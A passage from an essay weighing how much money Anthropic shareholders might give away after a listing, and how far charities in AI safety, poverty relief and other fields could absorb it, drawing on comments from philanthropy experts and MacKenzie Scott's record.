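An estimate like this has to assume that the valuations hold up, that shareholders give as much as they intend to, and that they give it away at a particular yearly rate. The last assumption matters as much as the others. Producing $37 billion in a year would take a pool of $740 billion if donors gave away 5% of their charitable money annually, but only $370 billion if they gave away 10%.

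The valuations are not secure either. Kiplinger reports that technology stocks fell on 4 December after news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat, at $50 billion, since the end of September. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, lost 12.2% in a day. Anthropic's stock rose, but OpenAI's shareholders presumably account for a large part of any estimate for the whole industry.

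Ransohoff's figure is nearly twice the total of the largest gifts by Americans last year, which was $19.2 billion according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn* (2026). MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon after her divorce from its founder, Jeff Bezos, gave a third of that total.

Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, doubts that such sums will reach charities easily. He told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't follow automatically from having the money. Donors have to choose a problem, find people who can work on it and decide how much to trust them. Garg has an interest in saying so, since his organisation helps donors do this, but the record supports his point.

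Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier donors, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has less reason to build lasting institutions, as Rockefeller and Carnegie did.

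Adam Nash of Daffy predicts faster giving because people who work in AI can already see its effects, and he says they are giving now. He would know if his own customers were giving quickly, but they are not a random sample of AI workers. A donor who expects AI to change everything might instead keep the money until it is clearer what the world needs.

Scott's giving is probably the best evidence that one person can give away a great deal of money quickly. By the end of 2025, she had given more than $26 billion in about six years, mostly in large gifts that charities could spend as they liked. She did this by choosing established organisations and asking for little paperwork. Food banks and universities could take Anthropic money in the same way.

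Small fields would find it harder to absorb the money. A tenth of the employees' pledges and Anthropic's match, valued at the listing price, could fund 60 organisations the size of the Center for AI Safety for ten years, based on Longterm Wiki's estimate of what the center raised from 2022 to 2024. There probably aren't 60 such organisations with experienced leaders, and creating them quickly would mean backing many people with no track record.

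Work on extreme poverty could absorb far more money. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and sharing $37 billion among them would give each about $46. GiveDirectly could not get cash to all of them soon, but the need would remain. It is harder for donors to find enough programmes that do several times as much good as cash, the kind GiveWell looks for. As donors fund the best ones, each further dollar does less good.

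How the giving is organised will also affect how much charities can absorb. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that his organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to dominate, because there was plenty of room for others. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. Hundreds of employees each giving a few million dollars could find small charities that a founder with $16 billion would overlook, but they would duplicate some of each other's research.

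Charities can usually do more with steady growth than with a sudden jump. Suppose a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Another $200,000 would increase its budget by 20% this year but by only 2% next year, and the early money could pay for the managers needed to spend the $10 million well. Anthropic's donors can't do much about the lock-up, but once it ends they could tell charities several years in advance what they plan to give.
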